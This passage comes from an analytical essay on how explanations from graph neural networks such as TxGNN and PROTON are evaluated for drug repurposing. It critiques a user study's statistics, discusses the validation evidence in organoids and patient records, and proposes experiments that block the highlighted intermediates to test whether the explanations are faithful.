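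With explanations, accuracy rose by 46% (p = 0.044) and confidence by 49% (p = 0.004), and participants took longer to decide (p = 0.001). Eleven of the twelve agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. The researchers did not adjust the p-values for multiple tests. A simple correction for three outcomes would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, which the accuracy result does not meet. The evidence that experts became more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate.

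The mix of correct and incorrect predictions creates another difficulty. Someone who accepts every prediction gets 12 of 16 right, or 75%. Suppose experts without explanations accept half of the predictions at random, which gives an accuracy of 50%. If the paths made them accept 96% of all predictions, good or bad, their accuracy would be

(12 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.04) / 16 = 0.73.

That is a relative increase of 46%, although nobody is any better at telling a good drug from a bad one. Responses to the four incorrect predictions would distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree, but twelve people judging four predictions makes only 48 trials across both conditions. Huang and colleagues report higher confidence in correct predictions, but their main text does not report confidence in the incorrect ones.

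This worry is plausible. In their 2022 design study for the same tool, Wang and colleagues cite research in which AI explanations manipulated users' trust.

A comparison with no explanation can show that the paths changed what experts did. It can't show that GraphMask's choice of paths was responsible, because any real path gives the expert facts about the drug and the disease. A pharmacologist who reads that a drug blocks the serotonin transporter can use that fact whether or not the model did. Other comparisons would separate these possibilities:

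| Shown with the prediction | What a comparison with TxGNN's paths would test |
|---|---|
| confidence score only | whether seeing paths changes judgements |
| a random real path between the same drug and disease | whether the choice of path matters |
| a plausible path that the prediction does not depend on | whether faithfulness helps the expert |
| a plausible path with a false step | whether experts notice bad biology |

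The plausible but wrong paths would be the most informative. For fluvoxamine and OCD, researchers could show experts a path through a receptor that the drug does not bind. If experts accepted the prediction as readily as when the path ran through the serotonin transporter, their approval would be poor evidence that an explanation is right. Researchers should also pair such false paths with incorrect predictions, since accepting a useless drug because of a convincing explanation is the serious error.

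Few groups have tested graph explanations on the people meant to use them. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) found only two papers on making such explanations accessible to domain experts, including the 2022 DrugExplorer study. Participants in the DrugExplorer study wanted more specific detail, and some summaries did not match how they usually reason.

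A newer tool, HypoChainer, lets experts ask a language model why a graph network made a prediction. According to *molIEreVIS*, a paper on a related tool, the answers draw on connections in the knowledge graph. An answer could therefore be fluent and correct about the graph without describing what the network used to make its prediction.

### Albumin, copper and prescriptions

Huang and colleagues also compared TxGNN's explanations for three rare diseases with the medical literature. For Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, the top-ranked drug was the acne treatment tretinoin. The explanation included albumin, the blood protein that transports tretinoin, and ALDH1A2, which they describe as the drug's target. They argue that tretinoin may help by stimulating collagen production in the skin. This is a reasonable argument for the drug, but albumin's role as a carrier does not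 explain the effect on collagen. They also cite a link between an albumin mutation and some forms of the syndrome, which supports the connection between albumin and the disease in the explanation.

For Kleefstra syndrome, a developmental disorder, TxGNN ranked the sedative zolpidem first. The explanatory path ran through GABRG2, a gene for part of the GABA receptor on which zolpidem acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sedation seems like the wrong effect for an underactive brain, but they cite anecdotal evidence and some clinical studies in which zolpidem temporarily made patients more alert. The path would look the same whether the drug helped or harmed, because its edges do not record that difference.

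A larger check used the health records of 1,272,085 patients in New York. For 478 diseases, the researchers compared how often doctors prescribed a drug to patients with the disease and to patients with other diseases, and expressed the result as a log odds ratio. The average was 2.26 for TxGNN's top new candidates, 1.09 for the bottom half of its rankings and 2.92 for approved treatments. If these are natural logarithms, the odds ratio was about three times as high for the top candidates as for the bottom half.

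The patient records support TxGNN's rankings, although patients may take a drug for another condition that often accompanies the disease. The records provide no evidence about the paths. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, TxGNN's top candidate was deferasirox, which had a very high log-odds ratio of 5.26 in the records. However, the supporting literature that Huang and colleagues cite is about removing iron from the liver. Even if deferasirox helps these patients, researchers would still have to find out whether it acts on copper, iron or something else.

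### PROTON's predictions in cells and health records

PROTON does have attention weights. Noori, Polonuer and colleagues (2025), in *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems*, trained this 578-million-parameter heterogeneous graph transformer on a graph of brain biology with 147,020 nodes and 7,366,745 edges. It uses HGT's scoring formula, with three layers and four heads. They tested its predictions in four main ways:

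| Disease | What PROTON ranked | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | genes and proteins | six genome-wide studies of α-synuclein, a protein that accumulates in the disease | genes found in five of the six studies ranked significantly high |
| Parkinson's | 696 pesticides | four that are toxic to neurons grown from a patient's cells | three ranked 9th, 118th and 119th |
| bipolar disorder | 8,160 drugs | brain organoids treated with calcitriol | partial recovery of protein levels |
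| Alzheimer's and related dementias | 8,160 drugs | health records of 610,524 patients | lower dementia risk with five of eight drugs |

The α-synuclein result is the broadest. Noori and colleagues excluded genes that the graph already linked to Parkinson's or α-synuclein, and PROTON beat a random-walk method on all six studies. They warn that the model may still favour well-connected nodes. The comparison partly accounts for this bias, because a random walk also visits such nodes more often.

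The pesticide result is based on four chemicals. Random rankings would place at least three of the four in the top quarter about 5% of the time. A small classifier made the predictions using only six numbers per pesticide, calculated from PROTON's embeddings, so the predictions are a step further removed from the attention weights.

The bipolar experiment tested a new candidate, calcitriol, the active form of vitamin D, in organoids. These are small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, here reprogrammed from people's cells. PROTON ranked calcitriol 114th. Noori and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score the top 200 drugs for likely efficacy, novelty, safety and "mechanistic rationale". Filtering by those scores left 57 drugs, which experts reviewed before the team chose calcitriol. The choice therefore reflects the judgement of the language model and the experts as well as PROTON's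 ranking.

The team gave calcitriol for a week to organoids from five patients and four healthy people. Before treatment, 512 proteins differed between the patients' organoids and the healthy ones. Treatment changed 633 proteins in the patients' organoids, including 73 of those 512. Based on those 73 proteins, four of the five treated patient samples resembled the healthy organoids more than the untreated patient organoids.

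Part of that recovery may come from how the team selected the proteins, because the same untreated patient samples appear in both comparisons. If a protein was high in those samples by chance, it would look abnormal next to the healthy organoids and would seem to recover in the treated ones. Choosing the proteins with one batch of untreated organoids and measuring recovery against another would avoid this. The experiment also had no low-ranked drug for comparison, so it can't show that PROTON's ranking helped find an active compound. The team did test lithium, the standard treatment, which affected a largely different set of proteins.

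In the dementia study, the largest reduction in risk was 37%, for aflibercept, which doctors inject into the eye to treat an eye disease. The analysis adjusted for age and sex but not for many other differences between treated and untreated patients. The risk may be lower because patients who get the drug see better and stay more active, because they were healthier to begin with, or because the drug acts on dementia itself.

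None of these tests involved attention weights. Noori and colleagues write that attention lets each node "focus on its most relevant neighbors", but only when describing the architecture. In the main text and methods, they do not use the weights to choose a hypothesis, explain a prediction or interpret an experiment. Their reasons for testing calcitriol come from earlier research on vitamin D and its receptor. PROTON's results are evidence that a model with attention can make useful predictions, but they do not establish whether its weights mean anything biologically.

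### Blocking the highlighted step

A successful drug trial confirms the prediction but not the proposed mechanism, because several mechanisms could produce the same success. If fluvoxamine relieves OCD, the prediction is right even if the explanation highlighted CYP2D6. Lin and colleagues (2019), cited by the DrugExplorer team, reported that off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action among cancer drugs in clinical trials, so a drug can kill tumour cells as predicted even if its supposed target plays no part.

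To test the stated reason, researchers would block the highlighted intermediate and see whether the drug's effect disappears. For calcitriol, they could disable the vitamin D receptor in some organoids and treat organoids with and without a working receptor. With invented values for a disease marker, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Organoids | Without calcitriol | With calcitriol | Drug's effect |
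|---|---|---|---|
| working receptor | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| disabled receptor, if the drug acts through it | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| disabled receptor, if it does not | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Calcitriol works in both scenarios, so the first row alone can't distinguish them. Noori and colleagues ran the equivalent of the first row but did not block the receptor or any other intermediate.

The untreated organoids with a disabled receptor are essential, because blocking an intermediate can itself change the disease marker. For example, removing the serotonin transporter could have much the same effect as fluvoxamine, which blocks it. The marker might then be 60 with or without fluvoxamine. The drug's lack of further effect, rather than a return to 100, would indicate that the explanation is correct. Where possible, a cleaner method is to replace the target with a mutated version that still works but does not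 bind the drug.

Blocking an enzyme that breaks down a drug could change the drug's effect even if the enzyme is not part of the mechanism. Blocking CYP2D6 in a patient, for example, would slow the breakdown of fluvoxamine and raise its concentration, so the experiment would have to keep the concentration constant. A negative result can also mislead if the drug has two targets and either one is enough to produce the effect, since blocking one would leave the effect intact.

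One successful case would be weak evidence about attention weights in general. A proper test would cover several drugs. For each drug, researchers would choose in advance some intermediates with large weights and some with small weights but a similar number of edges, and the people doing the experiments would not know which were which. If the weights reflect mechanism, blocking the high-weight intermediates should remove the drug's effect more often than blocking the low-weight ones.

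Each edge in PROTON's graph has 24 attention weights, from three layers, four heads and two directions. For such a test, the researchers would also have to decide how to combine these weights before seeing any results.

Kendiukhov's comparison of attention with CRISPR data came close to this design in that the experimenters had intervened on genes, but the experiments involved no drug and the models had no typed graph.

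The laboratory test also does not establish faithfulness. Disabling the vitamin D receptor in organoids would test whether calcitriol acts through it, but to find out whether PROTON relied on the receptor, researchers would have to remove the receptor's edges from the graph and rescore calcitriol for bipolar disorder.
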